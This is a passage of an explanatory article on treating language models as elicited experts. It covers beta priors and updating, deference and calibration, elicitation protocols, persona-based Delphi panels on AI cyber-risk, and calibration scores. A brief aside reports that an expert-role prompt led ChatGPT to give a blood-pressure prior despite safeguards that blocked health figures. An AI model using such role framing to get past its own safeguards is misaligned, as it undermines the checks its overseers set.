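# Language models as elicited experts: checking their calibration and weighting their judgments as scientific priors

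## What it means to treat a language model as an expert

Expert elicitation is a set procedure for turning someone's knowledge into a probability or a probability distribution. Engineers and regulators rely on it where data are scarce. They ask specialists how likely a component is to fail, or how many people a contaminant will make ill, and use the answers in a calculation. Researchers now put similar questions to large language models, which are programs trained on an enormous body of text to continue a given passage. These models are appealing because they have processed far more of the scientific literature than any person could read, and they answer at once for a fraction of a specialist's fee. Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024), in *Had enough of experts?*, asked whether that makes a language model an expert. The answer depends on what "expert" means and how the model's estimate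 will be used.

### A prior, ten trials and a posterior

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how often a new procedure works. Before running any trials, an analyst asks a language model for the success rate and gets the answer "Beta(18, 2)". Beta distributions are a family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1, so they can describe unknown rates. Two parameters, α and β, determine the curve. Its height at a rate p is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α+β). The model's answer therefore has a mean of 0.90 and puts 95% of the probability between about 0.74 and 0.99. This answer is a prior, a probability distribution that states what someone believes about a quantity before using the data at hand.

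The laboratory then runs ten trials, and six succeed. The likelihood is the probability of that result under each possible success rate, here proportional to p^6 × (1−p)^4. Bayes' rule tells the analyst to multiply the prior by the likelihood and rescale the product so that it sums to one:

p^17 × (1−p)^1 × p^6 × (1−p)^4 = p^23 × (1−p)^5

That is the curve of Beta(24, 6), which has a mean of 0.80. It is the posterior, the distribution that results from updating a prior on data. Updating a beta prior only requires adding the number of successes to α and the number of failures to β.

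Without the model's answer, an analyst might have started from the flat prior Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates as equally likely, and would have finished at Beta(7, 5), with a mean of 0.58. The model's answer moved the estimate by more than twenty percentage points. That single answer made the estimate much more accurate if the procedure works about 85% of the time, but less accurate if it works half the time.

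How far an answer moves the estimate depends on its prior effective sample size, the number of observations that would carry as much information as the prior does. For a beta distribution the usual shortcut is α + β, so Beta(18, 2) counts for 20 observations, twice as many as the laboratory made. Answers with the same mean can differ enormously in this respect:

| Prior | Mean | Effective sample size | Mean after 6 successes in 10 |
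|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), flat | 0.50 | 2 | 0.58 |
| Beta(4.5, 0.5) | 0.90 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Beta(18, 2) | 0.90 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Beta(180, 20) | 0.90 | 200 | 0.89 |

The arithmetic doesn't check whether the source's 20 or 200 is justified. Selby and colleagues used the same shortcut to compare the confidence of several models on 25 invented estimation tasks. One small model, Mistral 7B, occasionally gave an α of 1,000 or more, which would produce a prior that ten trials would not visibly change.

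### Adopting the expert's number

One way to earn the 20 is to be a source whose probabilities the analyst would simply take over. Philosophers have built a definition on this. Haim Gaifman proposed in 1988 that an expert, for a given person, is someone whose probability that person would adopt merely on learning it; Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, quotes the definition and notes how common it is in Bayesian statistics. For a statement A it comes to

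P(A | the expert says x) = x

This is the deference principle. Gallow's *Local and global deference* distinguishes this version, which concerns a single number, from one that concerns the expert's entire probability function. The single-number version applies to a model that answers "90%", while a model that answers "Beta(18, 2)" is closer to the other case. But Gallow also proves that the two norms differ only in one peculiar sort of case, so the single-number version is enough.

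Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, uses a weather forecaster to show what deference takes for granted. To adopt her 60% for rain is to assume that she has all of one's own information and more, and also that she draws the right conclusions from it. Either assumption can fail. She may be drunk. Or she may be sober and unaware that her listener has been secretly seeding the clouds, in which case the listener should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an advisor whom one treats this way a guru, and writes the rule as

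P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H | X)

where P′ is the advisor's probability function and X is whatever the listener knows that the advisor does not. Full deference of either sort is rarely reasonable, in Elga's view. A listener who hears that the forecaster expects snow will expect snow too, but one who hears that she expects a rain of eggplants will start to doubt the forecaster.

Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, had already distinguished similarly between a database expert, who has more data, and an analyst expert, who is better at judging data. In court, an eyewitness serves as a database expert, and a psychiatrist serves as an analyst expert who may know less about the case than the judge does.

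A language model looks like a database expert because it has plainly read more than anyone. But deferring to a database expert makes sense only if one has no relevant evidence that the expert lacks, and a laboratory with ten fresh trials has such evidence. In the running example, the analyst therefore takes from the model what was known before the trials and uses Bayes' rule to weigh the ten results. An analyst who instead pasted the results into the prompt and asked for a new estimate would be treating the model as a guru, and would need some reason to think that it weighs evidence well.

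Even forming a prior takes judgment, unless the answer has already been published. *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tests models on figures computed by applying randomly chosen conditions to large public datasets, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain range of mercury in the blood. Hardly anyone will have published that number, so a model has to work it out from related facts. Across six models, the newest from 2025, the priors were worth about five observations each. Posteriors that started from these priors still tended to be more accurate than those that started from a flat one. If the model in the running example had expressed five observations' worth of confidence instead of twenty, the posterior mean would have been 0.70.

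A model's training data is contaminated when it contains the answers or the dataset that the model's judgment is later tested on or combined with. Selby and colleagues showed three models a single row from each of eleven datasets, with the column headings removed, and asked which dataset it came from. GPT-3.5 recognised six, Gemini 1.5 Pro five and Llama 2 70B two. If the laboratory's ten trials had been in the model's training text, and the model had used them properly, Beta(18, 2) would already include them. Beta(18, 2) would then be the correct posterior, and updating it to Beta(24, 6) would count the trials twice.

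### The expert's statement as data

Another tradition does without deference. Whatever an expert says is an event in the world, like a reading on a gauge, and one can ask what the event is evidence for. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, presented the first theory of consulting experts that fits entirely within the Bayesian view of probability. The approach later acquired the name supra-Bayesian, which Roussos traces to Keeney and Raiffa in 1976. As *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* describes it, the decision maker treats the experts' opinions as data and combines them with his or her own prior by Bayes' rule. For a statement A and a report r,

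P(A | r) = P(r | A) × P(A) / P(r)

The hard part is estimating the likelihood, which is how probable an answer of "90%" from this source would be if A were true and if A were false.

An analyst can use a model's track record to estimate how likely it is to give a particular answer when a statement is true and when it is false. For example, the analyst might put 1,000 settled statements to a model, half of them true, and find that it answers "90%" to 180 of the true ones and 20 of the false ones. The two likelihoods are 180/500 = 0.36 and 20/500 = 0.04, a ratio of nine to one. Because true and false statements were equally common, a new statement of the same kind that gets a "90%" has a 0.90 probability of being true. The full supra-Bayesian calculation therefore gives the same number as the model. If the counts were 120 and 80 instead, the ratio would be 1.5, and the same "90%" would imply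 a probability of 0.60.

The two cases differ in calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the statements turn out true. Of the 200 statements given a probability of 90%, 180 were true in one case and 120 in the other. When a source is calibrated, the likelihoods make Bayes' rule return the stated probability, so treating the answer as data gives the same result as deferring to it. Roussos finds this connection in a 1982 paper by Dennis Lindley, who called an expert "probability calibrated" for a listener if the supra-Bayesian calculation leaves the expert's number unchanged. When the source is miscalibrated, only the supra-Bayesian calculation still gives the right answer.

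A poorly calibrated source can still be useful. The discussion of *Local Trust*, a LessWrong post about relying on other people's forecasts, includes an extreme example in which Alice's probability of rain is always either 0.6 or 0.4. A listener who started at 0.5 becomes certain it will rain if she says 0.6, and certain it won't if she says 0.4. Alice is massively underconfident, but the listener would still rather bet using her forecasts than a coin flip.

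A source's calibration depends on the questions it is asked. The well-calibrated model from the first case could be poorly calibrated on a set of long-shot hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. If it still says "90%" for 36% of the true hypotheses and 4% of the false ones, the likelihood ratio is nine to one and the prior odds are one to nine, so a hypothesis rated "90%" has a 0.50 probability of being true. An analyst who trusted the rating because of the model's earlier record would be far too confident.

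In a follow-up, *Combining Expert Judgments*, Morris proved a simpler rule for whole distributions. A decision maker with one calibrated expert should multiply the expert's distribution by his or her own prior and normalise. With a flat prior, the result is the expert's Beta(18, 2) unchanged. An analyst whose own prior was Beta(5, 5), centred on 0.50, would get Beta(22, 6), with a mean of 0.79 before the first trial. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* objects that this rule gives the decision maker no way to express how far the two assessments depend on each other. If the analyst formed that Beta(5, 5) by reading a dozen papers that were also in the model's training text, multiplication counts the papers twice. The paper concludes that to calibrate the expert properly, the decision maker has to assess the likelihood that the rule was supposed to avoid.

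Roussos thinks this is too much to ask of real people, who would need a view on how likely each expert is to give each possible answer to every question, including questions they have never heard of. It is easier with a language model, because an analyst can put a thousand settled questions to it in an afternoon and tally its responses, provided that the correct answers were not in its training data.

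### What people want the number for

The most direct use of a language model's judgments is to form a prior for a parameter in a statistical model, as in the running example. Analysts may also ask a language model how plausible a hypothesis is, so that a laboratory or an automated research system can decide which ideas to pursue. Predictions about results can also guide the choice of experiments. Selby and colleagues give the example of a consultant on a fixed fee of €1,100 who needs €1,000 worth of samples to reach the required precision, leaving a profit of €100. If prior knowledge allows the same precision with half the samples, the profit rises to €600.

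That sum assumes the prior knowledge is sound, and the uses differ in how soon someone would discover an error. If the model gives a bad prior for a success rate, data from enough trials will outweigh it. But a hypothesis that the model rated at 2% may never be tested, so nobody would learn that the rating was wrong.

### How a model differs from a human specialist

A specialist tires after a few dozen questions, but an analyst can ask a model the same question a thousand times. This makes it practical to build long track records and to see how much the answers vary. Some of the variation depends on a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Selby and colleagues got mostly consistent answers because they set this randomness to zero, so the consistency is only weak evidence of what the model knows.

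An analyst can ask a toxicologist which studies an estimate is based on and check their quality. A model will also list studies if asked, but that list is more generated text, and the studies on it may not be the ones that influenced its estimate.

The priors also shifted somewhat when Selby and colleagues told their models to answer as an expert, a non-expert or a conference of experts. They differed more between models than between tasks. For typical small-to-medium effects in psychology, most models centred their priors on 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations, while GPT-4 centred its prior on 0.5. These models are now several generations old, but an analyst who reports a prior from any model should say which model and which prompt produced it.

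The analogy with human experts is most likely to mislead when an analyst asks one model the same question many times. A thousand replies from one model are a thousand samples of one opinion. The simple deference principle does not help because, as Roussos points out, it does not distinguish one expert's report from a unanimous report by many. An analyst who counted a hundred replies of Beta(18, 2) as a hundred specialists would give them the weight of 2,000 observations, and observing six successes in ten trials would then barely change the estimate. A different company's model does not automatically provide a second opinion either, since models that share training text tend to share mistakes.

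### The objection that a model has no beliefs

Elicitation is usually understood as drawing out a belief that the expert already holds. A geologist who says "90%" has a view about the rock and would act on it. One objection to treating a language model as an expert is that it has no such view. According to this objection, the model produced "Beta(18, 2)" because those characters were a likely continuation of the prompt. A reworded prompt might have produced "Beta(8, 4)", and there is no fact about which of the two the model believes. The standard tools then seem out of place. A proper scoring rule, for instance, gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they believe, so it has nothing to elicit from a source without beliefs.

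An analyst can accept all of this and still use the number. A barometer has no beliefs about rain, but people with a record of its readings and the weather that followed can tell how strongly a falling needle indicates rain. The supra-Bayesian calculation needs the same kind of record and doesn't require the source to have beliefs. Neither does Gaifman's condition, if it is read as a condition on what the listener would think after hearing the number. If the claims a model marks "90%" come true nine times in ten on questions like the one at hand, an analyst has a reason to use its "90%" whether or not it expresses a belief.

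The objection still limits what a model's record can show. A geologist's beliefs are connected, so a good record on one set of questions gives some reassurance about the next. If a model has nothing comparable, its record applies only to a particular combination of model, prompt and type of question, and changing any of them means scoring it again. Where outcomes never become known, there is no record to score, so the barometer reply doesn't apply.

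## How to ask for a probability distribution

A model's track record holds only for the prompt that produced it, so an analyst has to settle the prompt first. Small choices in the prompt can change the answer, as they do with people. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes an exercise with about 180 participants in training courses. They gave the probability that more than 8 million of the 18.8 million people in England and Wales who gave the 2011 census an answer other than "Christian" were Muslim, and the probability that more than 2 million were. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities to both, on average, than those who saw the 2 million question first. The first number had become an anchor, a starting value from which people adjust too little.

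Statisticians and ecologists have designed protocols to limit such effects when questioning human experts. An analyst can copy many of the steps into a prompt.

### How the human protocols work

Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, mainly for small groups of experts who meet with a facilitator, though it also works with one expert. Before the meeting, the organisers collect the relevant evidence in a dossier, which counters availability, the habit of judging by whatever comes to mind most easily, such as a recent study or one's own. Each expert then privately writes down a plausible range, wide enough that a value outside it would be very surprising. The facilitator asks the experts to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside their range, and anyone who could believe the report should widen the range. Starting with the extremes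 works against overconfidence, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it.

In the quartile method, the expert next names a median, the value the truth is equally likely to fall above or below, and then the quartiles, which split each half into two equally likely parts. For Beta(18, 2), the prior in the running example, the median is 0.91 and the quartiles are 0.86 and 0.95. The facilitator suggests no numbers that could act as anchors. O'Hagan distrusts the more common request for a 95% range, because people don't seem to distinguish 95% from "almost sure". In a small exercise about a drive to Heathrow airport, participants' first upper limit averaged about 90 minutes whether they were asked to be 95% sure or "almost sure".

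The roulette method is easier. The expert divides the plausible range into about ten bins and distributes counters among them. But people tend to spread probability too evenly over the categories they are shown. When O'Hagan asked how many medals China would win at the next Summer Olympics, participants gave "less than 60" an average probability of 0.077. Participants who saw that category split in two gave the two halves a total of 0.104.

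After the private round, the experts compare and discuss their judgments. They then agree on the distribution that a rational impartial observer would hold after listening to them. In discussion, junior people defer to senior ones and groups drift toward overconfident agreement, so the facilitator has to watch for both.

Delphi avoids those hazards by keeping the experts anonymous. They send in estimates with reasons, a facilitator circulates a summary, and they revise their estimates over two or more rounds. But the experts debate less, and misunderstandings can go unnoticed. The European Food Safety Authority's first attempt at a version of Delphi for probabilities failed because the experts had either not read or not understood the emailed instructions.

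IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is a two-round Delphi with a real discussion in the middle. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, set out its four-step question: the lowest plausible value, the highest, the best guess, and how sure the expert is that the truth lies in the range. The analyst then stretches or shrinks each range to a common level. With a best guess B, a lower bound L, a stated confidence C and a target level S, the new lower bound is

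B − (B − L) × S/C

and the upper bound follows in the same way. An expert who is 60% sure of a range from 0.70 to 0.95, with a best guess of 0.85, gets an 80% range from 0.65 to 0.98. The detour looks pointless, but earlier experiments found that experts were less overconfident when they had to choose their own confidence level.

Experts using IDEA hold a discussion to find out whether they have all understood the question in the same way, and they don't have to agree. In an example from Hemming and colleagues, all but one of the experts put the density of starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef at 0.50 or less, but the outlier pulled the group's average up to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true value of 0.14. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues,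 2018) reports a larger test, in which the pooled judgment almost always beat the individuals. Roger Cooke's protocol leaves out the discussion and weights experts by their scores on seed questions, whose answers the analyst already knows.

### Parameters, quantiles, samples and imaginary data

The quickest way to get a probability distribution from a model is to ask for its parameters. *LLM-Prior* (Huang, 2025) gave Gemini 2.5 short descriptions of a coin and asked for the α and β of a beta distribution. "I have no information about the coin" produced Beta(1, 1), the correct flat prior. A description from someone "quite confident" that the coin was fair produced Beta(5, 5). That is equivalent to only ten observations and leaves a 95% range from about 0.21 to 0.79, which few people would consider confident. The parameters have no everyday meaning, so errors in them are hard for the analyst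 or the model to detect. The prompt also supplied all the relevant knowledge, so the test measured how well the model turned a description into a distribution, not its knowledge of coins.

Asking for parameters also limits the answer to one family of curves. A beta distribution can't peak at both 0.3 and 0.8, which someone might want if the procedure depends on a reagent that either works or doesn't. A mixture of several curves can have both peaks, and AutoElicit, a method from Capstick and colleagues, builds such a mixture by eliciting several normal distributions.

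Quantiles are easier to interpret, and they let the analyst choose the distribution family afterwards. They don't determine the distribution's shape beyond the outermost quantiles, so two distributions with the same quartiles can give probabilities that differ tenfold for a one-in-a-thousand event. Asking for the 5th and 95th percentiles narrows that gap, but a model may have picked up the human habit of attaching "95%" to any wide range.

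An analyst can also ask for a single number many times and count the answers. The spread of the answers depends on the randomness setting as well as the model's beliefs. Hopkins, Renda and Carbin, cited by Selby and colleagues, found that repeated sampling does not give reasonable distributions even when the task is only to produce random numbers.

The most indirect method is to have the model make up data. Suppose it invents 20 trials of the laboratory's procedure, 18 of them successes. Updating a flat prior on these trials gives Beta(19, 3). The method helps most when parameters are hard to think about. Gouk and Gao used it for logistic regression, in which the coefficients act on the logarithm of the odds. However, the prior doesn't reflect the model's own confidence, because its strength depends on how many trials the analyst requests. If the analyst had asked for 200 trials and received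 180 successes, the prior would have been about ten times as strong.

### Do the answers fit together?

An analyst can find some errors without knowing the truth. Beta(18, 2) implies a probability of 0.92 that the success rate is above 0.8. If the analyst asks the model for the probability of that claim and, in a separate conversation, the probability of its negation, the answers should be close to 0.92 and 0.08. Answers of 0.85 and 0.30 add up to 1.15, so at least one of them is wrong. The conversations have to be separate because a model that can see its first answer can subtract it from 1 to get the second.

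Different methods of elicitation should also give similar distributions for the same quantity. Suppose the model that answered "Beta(18, 2)" is asked for quartiles instead and gives 0.70, 0.80 and 0.88. These fit Beta(7, 2), which is worth nine observations rather than 20. After six successes in ten trials, the estimate would be 0.80 with the Beta(18, 2) prior and 0.68 with the Beta(7, 2) prior. An analyst who asked only once would not know that the choice of question affected the estimate more than several of the trials did.

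O'Hagan's exercises suggest further checks. A questioner can reverse the order of two questions, or split one bin in two and see whether its total probability changes. Rewording the question should not change the answer much, as long as the new wording doesn't reveal the questioner's opinion, which can shift a model's answer for other reasons.

Passing these tests shows little, since a model that answers 0.5 to every yes-or-no question satisfies the negation check perfectly. Failing them is more informative, because the size of the disagreement between answers gives a minimum for how uncertain the prior should be.

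### Casting a model as an expert

Selby and colleagues made what they believed to be the first direct attempt to elicit such distributions from a model in the role of a domain expert. The model wrote its own role description for each task, and the prompt then required it to return only a distribution. As a side effect, although ChatGPT's safeguards kept it from giving figures on some health topics, it readily supplied a normal prior with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 10 for a random person's systolic blood pressure.

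The comparison was an earlier study in which six psychology researchers had built histograms of typical effect sizes and correlations in their specialisms. The models answered similar questions in expert and non-expert roles, with and without a mention of SHELF. Their distributions for correlations bore little resemblance to the psychologists'. GPT-4 gave a symmetric curve with one peak, while the other models gave a bathtub shape, with the probability concentrated at both extremes, which is implausible for typical correlations in psychology.

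Changing the expert's sub-field had no noticeable effect. Some models gave distributions with fatter tails when told to act as an expert or to use SHELF, which is the right direction for a protocol meant to reduce overconfidence. Mistral 7B gave the same tail shape whatever role it was assigned. These results don't test SHELF itself, because the models saw the protocol's name and replied once, without a dossier of evidence or a facilitator to challenge their ranges.

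Weather was a harder test because the answers could be checked against historical records. Selby and colleagues asked for the typical daily temperature and rainfall in December in 25 cities. They then counted how many real observations a simple statistical model would need before it predicted better than the language model's prior. In many cases the number was two, the minimum the method allowed, so the prior was nearly useless. The priors were slightly better for larger cities, as one would expect if more had been written about them, but not clearly better for cities in English-speaking countries.

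A prior can change a scientific conclusion while barely affecting how well the model fits the data. In another experiment, on teachers' job satisfaction, priors from GPT-4o reduced a statistical model's typical error only from 2.337 to 2.327, but lowered the estimated effect of teacher induction from 0.74 to 0.62.

### A Delphi panel made of one model

A single reply leaves out most of the steps in protocols for human experts. The demand for a fuller procedure comes largely from risk analysts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes models of AI-related harm with tens of parameters, each needing an estimate at five levels of AI capability. Few specialists have time to make so many estimates, and participants in the workshop reported in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) proposed simulated experts as a replacement or supplement. The report recommends using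 them within a structured process such as Delphi.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, built such a process. They give one language model five personas, which for questions about hacking include a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona reads the same evidence and returns an estimate, a plausible range and a rationale. The model also plays the mediator, who summarises the replies without names, and the personas then revise. In symbols, persona j's estimate in round r is

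q(j, r) = M(Q, E, π(j), F(r−1))

where M is the language model, Q the question, E the evidence, π(j) the persona's description and F(r−1) the feedback from the previous round. In round one there is no feedback, so the five estimates differ only through π(j) and random variation. Everything the panel knows beyond the prompt comes from the same M.

Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panel on questions with known answers, using a single round and no mediator. They took published results from three sets of hacking tasks, hid the success rate of one AI agent, and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' results. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, the estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the other agents' average success rate gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

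The highest correlations slightly overstate how well the method works. The BountyBench benchmark mixes three types of task, and agents fix most of the flaws they are shown but detect almost none on their own. Anyone who knows this gets a high correlation, even if they cannot tell a good agent from a bad one. Within a single type of task, the correlation was 0.71.

On the other two benchmarks, hiding the names of the agents and the benchmark turned the correlations negative, so the panel's predictions had relied on information about particular AI systems. Memorised results don't seem to explain this, because the errors were roughly three to four times as large when Lorenz and Fritz asked for the success rates on Cybench, the oldest of the three benchmarks, without showing any other results.

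The ranges were much worse than the point estimates. They contained the true value in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz caution against reading them as calibrated intervals, and the prompt attached no percentage to them. But a SHELF facilitator would expect a plausible range to rarely miss the true value. An analyst who turned these ranges into priors would be treating the panel's knowledge as equivalent to far more observations than it was.

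### Agreement with human panels

Most questions that need elicitation have no answer to look up. For these questions, Lorenz and Fritz reran three human studies with two rounds and a mediator. The smallest was a pilot by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. Cybersecurity experts looked at five hacking tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimated the probability that criminals would create working malware with an AI that could solve that task but nothing harder. Without AI, the probability was 25%.

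The experts worked in two groups. One concluded that an AI able to solve hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other concluded that puzzles are too unlike real malware development to matter much. Lorenz and Fritz report an average gap of 16.6 points between the groups. GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5.0 points of the first group's, and Opus 4.1's were within 12.8. GPT-5.1's estimates could plausibly have come from a member of the first group, but that isn't evidence that the first group was right.

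A larger study of ransomware, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), put nine experts through two rounds of IDEA and compared their estimates with those of simulated experts. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to the humans' but often predicted much smaller increases in quantities, such as the number of attackers. They were also less uncertain than the humans throughout.

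Lorenz and Fritz also found agreement on probabilities and trouble with quantities, but the direction of the error depended on the model. Given a baseline of ten criminal groups, the median human estimate for the most capable AI was 30, while GPT-5.1 estimated 27 and Opus 4.1 estimated 175. Both models had listed the same obstacles to growth, such as law enforcement and a crowded market, so an analyst could not have judged from their rationales which number to believe.

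In the third study, Bamber and colleagues (2019) asked 22 specialists for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise up to 2300. Lorenz and Fritz conclude from all three studies that model panels track human medians near known baselines and diverge from them on long extrapolations. The ice-sheet results fit this pattern only loosely. For 2050 under strong warming, both models gave about 65 millimetres and the specialists gave 120, which is a small gap in millimetres but nearly a factor of two. For 2300, the two models differed from each other by a factor of 2.6. The study was also old enough to have been in the models' training data.

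A panel of this kind is easy to rerun, so Lorenz and Fritz added observations made after 2018 and asked GPT-5.1 again. Its medians fell by 11 to 28%. Nobody knows whether a few years of data should change a forecast for 2300 that much, and Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that they should.

### The ransom question

One large disagreement in the ransomware study came from the wording of a question. The experts' worksheet listed a 30% payment rate and an average payment of $550,000 among victims who pay, followed by a question about the mean ransom across successful attacks. That could mean the average among victims who pay ($550,000) or the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing (0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000). The human experts used the first reading, while four of the five personas in each model panel used the second.

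Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the models' reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its answer. They then restated the question so that it asked explicitly for the amount paid by those who pay. These are the median first-round estimates:

| Panel | With the least capable AI | With the most capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | $550,000 | $750,000 |
| GPT-5.1, original wording | $180,000 | $220,000 |
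| Opus 4.1, original wording | $175,000 | $575,000 |
| GPT-5.1, restated | $575,000 | $700,000 |
| Opus 4.1, restated | $575,000 | $1,000,000 |

Restating the question closed the gap at the starting point, though Opus 4.1 still forecast a steeper rise in ransoms. The models' reading of the original question was arguably the more literal one. The human answers were the reference because they matched what the risk model required, but a human panel that had misread the question would have looked just as authoritative.

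In IDEA, the mediator's job would be to catch this sort of confusion, but here the mediator made it worse. One Opus persona had started from $550,000 and estimated $575,000. After the mediator's summary described one expert as notably higher than the rest, that persona's next response called its estimate an outlier and lowered it to $275,000. Its GPT-5.1 counterpart kept its estimate, and its response suggested that the others were mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. The Opus personas' written rationales never mentioned the issue, so a human facilitator who read only those would have seen the panel converging with no sign of a problem.

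### What the personas add

A panel of personas can reveal different readings of a question. In the ransom case, one persona in five read the question differently, which a single query would probably have missed. Personas also produce different arguments, which an analyst can check against the evidence. The minority answers matter most for this purpose, so the analyst should read them before a mediator summarises the panel's answers.

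Personas add much less to the range of opinion than different models do. On the ransomware questions, personas running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. Lorenz and Fritz also replaced the five security specialists in the malware study with five copies of one generic "superforecaster". The panel's estimates changed by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1, so the specialists' invented careers contributed little.

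After mediation, the difference between personas fell from 2.4 points to 0.5, but the difference between models fell only from 4.8 to 4.4. When a human panel agrees after discussion, people with separate knowledge may have persuaded one another. Personas have no separate knowledge to exchange unless the analyst gives them different evidence. The final half-point spread between personas is far too small to use as the margin of error, since switching to the other company's model would change the answer by almost nine times as much.

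## How calibration is scored

Lorenz and Fritz checked their language-model panels by counting how often the panels' ranges contained the true value. This is the simplest check, but a model could pass it without knowing anything by answering "between 0 and 1" to every question about a success rate. A useful score has to penalize ranges that are too wide to be informative as well as ranges that miss the true value.

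### Three models and a hundred statements

Suppose an analyst gives three models 100 statements, half of them true, and asks for the probability that each is true. The base-rate model gives every statement 0.5. The careful model gives 0.9 to 50 statements, of which 45 are true, and 0.1 to the other 50, of which 5 are true. The overconfident model sorts the statements the same way but gives probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01.

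| Model | On the right side of 0.5 | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | never | 0 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| Careful | 90% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| Overconfident | 90% | 0.09 | 0.098 | 0.470 |

The base-rate model is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it gives every statement the same probability. The careful model is just as well calibrated and also sharp, meaning that its probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The overconfident model's probabilities fall on the correct side of 50% as often as the careful model's, so it is equally accurate and only its calibration is worse. Lower is better for the three scores on the right.

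### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The Brier score of a stated probability p is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A forecaster who believes that the probability is q, but states p, expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term on the right depends on p, and it is smallest when p = q, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. That makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The absolute difference between p and y would not be a proper score, because someone who believed 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 0.7 and only 0.30 for saying 1.

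A language model may have no belief q, but the algebra still holds if q is the share of true statements among all those to which the model assigned probability p. Then (p − q)² measures miscalibration, and q(1 − q) measures how evenly the group is split between true and false statements. For the overconfident model, these terms are 0.0081 and 0.09.

Forecasts with the same total score can differ in calibration. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, consider a forecaster who gives heads a probability of one half on every toss of a coin. After 100 tosses, the total score is the same whether the coin landed heads 50 times or 100 times, but the miscalibration term is 0 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. The mixing term makes up the difference. An analyst assessing calibration should therefore report the two terms separately.

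The log score is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. The penalty for giving a false statement a probability of 0.99 is 4.6, for 0.9999 it is 9.2, and for 1 it is infinite. For this reason, *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026), which uses log scores to decide how much to trust different language models, limits how close to zero a probability can get.

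A prior is a whole distribution, so it needs a score of its own. To compute the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, the analyst treats "the true value is at most t" as a yes-or-no statement, takes its Brier score, and adds up the results for every possible t:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1[x ≤ t])² dt

Here F(t) is the probability the distribution gives to values up to t, x is the true value, and the bracket equals 1 if x ≤ t and 0 otherwise. If the true success rate is 0.9, a prior spread evenly between 0.8 and 1 scores 0.017 and a flat prior from 0 to 1 scores 0.243. If the true rate is 0.5, the narrow prior scores 0.367 and the flat one 0.083.

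The CRPS is expressed in the units of the quantity being estimated, so it is awkward to average over different questions. Colson and Cooke give the example of adding an error in colony-forming units of a bacterium to one in micrograms of nitrogen per litre. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) introduced a version that does not depend on the scale.

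### Expected calibration error and its bins

Machine-learning researchers often report expected calibration error, which leaves sharpness out entirely. They sort the statements into bins by stated probability, for example from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.1 to 0.2, and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |stated_b − true_b|

where n_b is the number of statements in bin b, n is the total number, stated_b is the average stated probability in the bin, and true_b is the share of its statements that are true. The base-rate model gets a perfect zero. Expected calibration error is therefore not a proper scoring rule, and a model with real knowledge could improve its result by hiding that knowledge behind the base rate.

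The measured calibration error also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.65 to 100 statements, of which 85 are true, and 0.85 to another 100, of which 65 are true. Its calibration error is 0.20 if the bins are 0.1 wide. With a single bin from 0.5 to 1, the error is 0, because the average stated probability and the share of true statements are both 0.75.

Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem, because each holds few statements. If a bin holds five statements marked 0.9, the share that are true can be 80% or 100% but never 90%, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show an average error of about 0.12 in that bin. Published figures are comparable only if the researchers used the same bins and similar numbers of statements.

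### Cooke's calibration score

Roger Cooke designed his Classical Model for numerical questions and small numbers of human experts. Scientists relied on it during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat, as Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) recount in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*.

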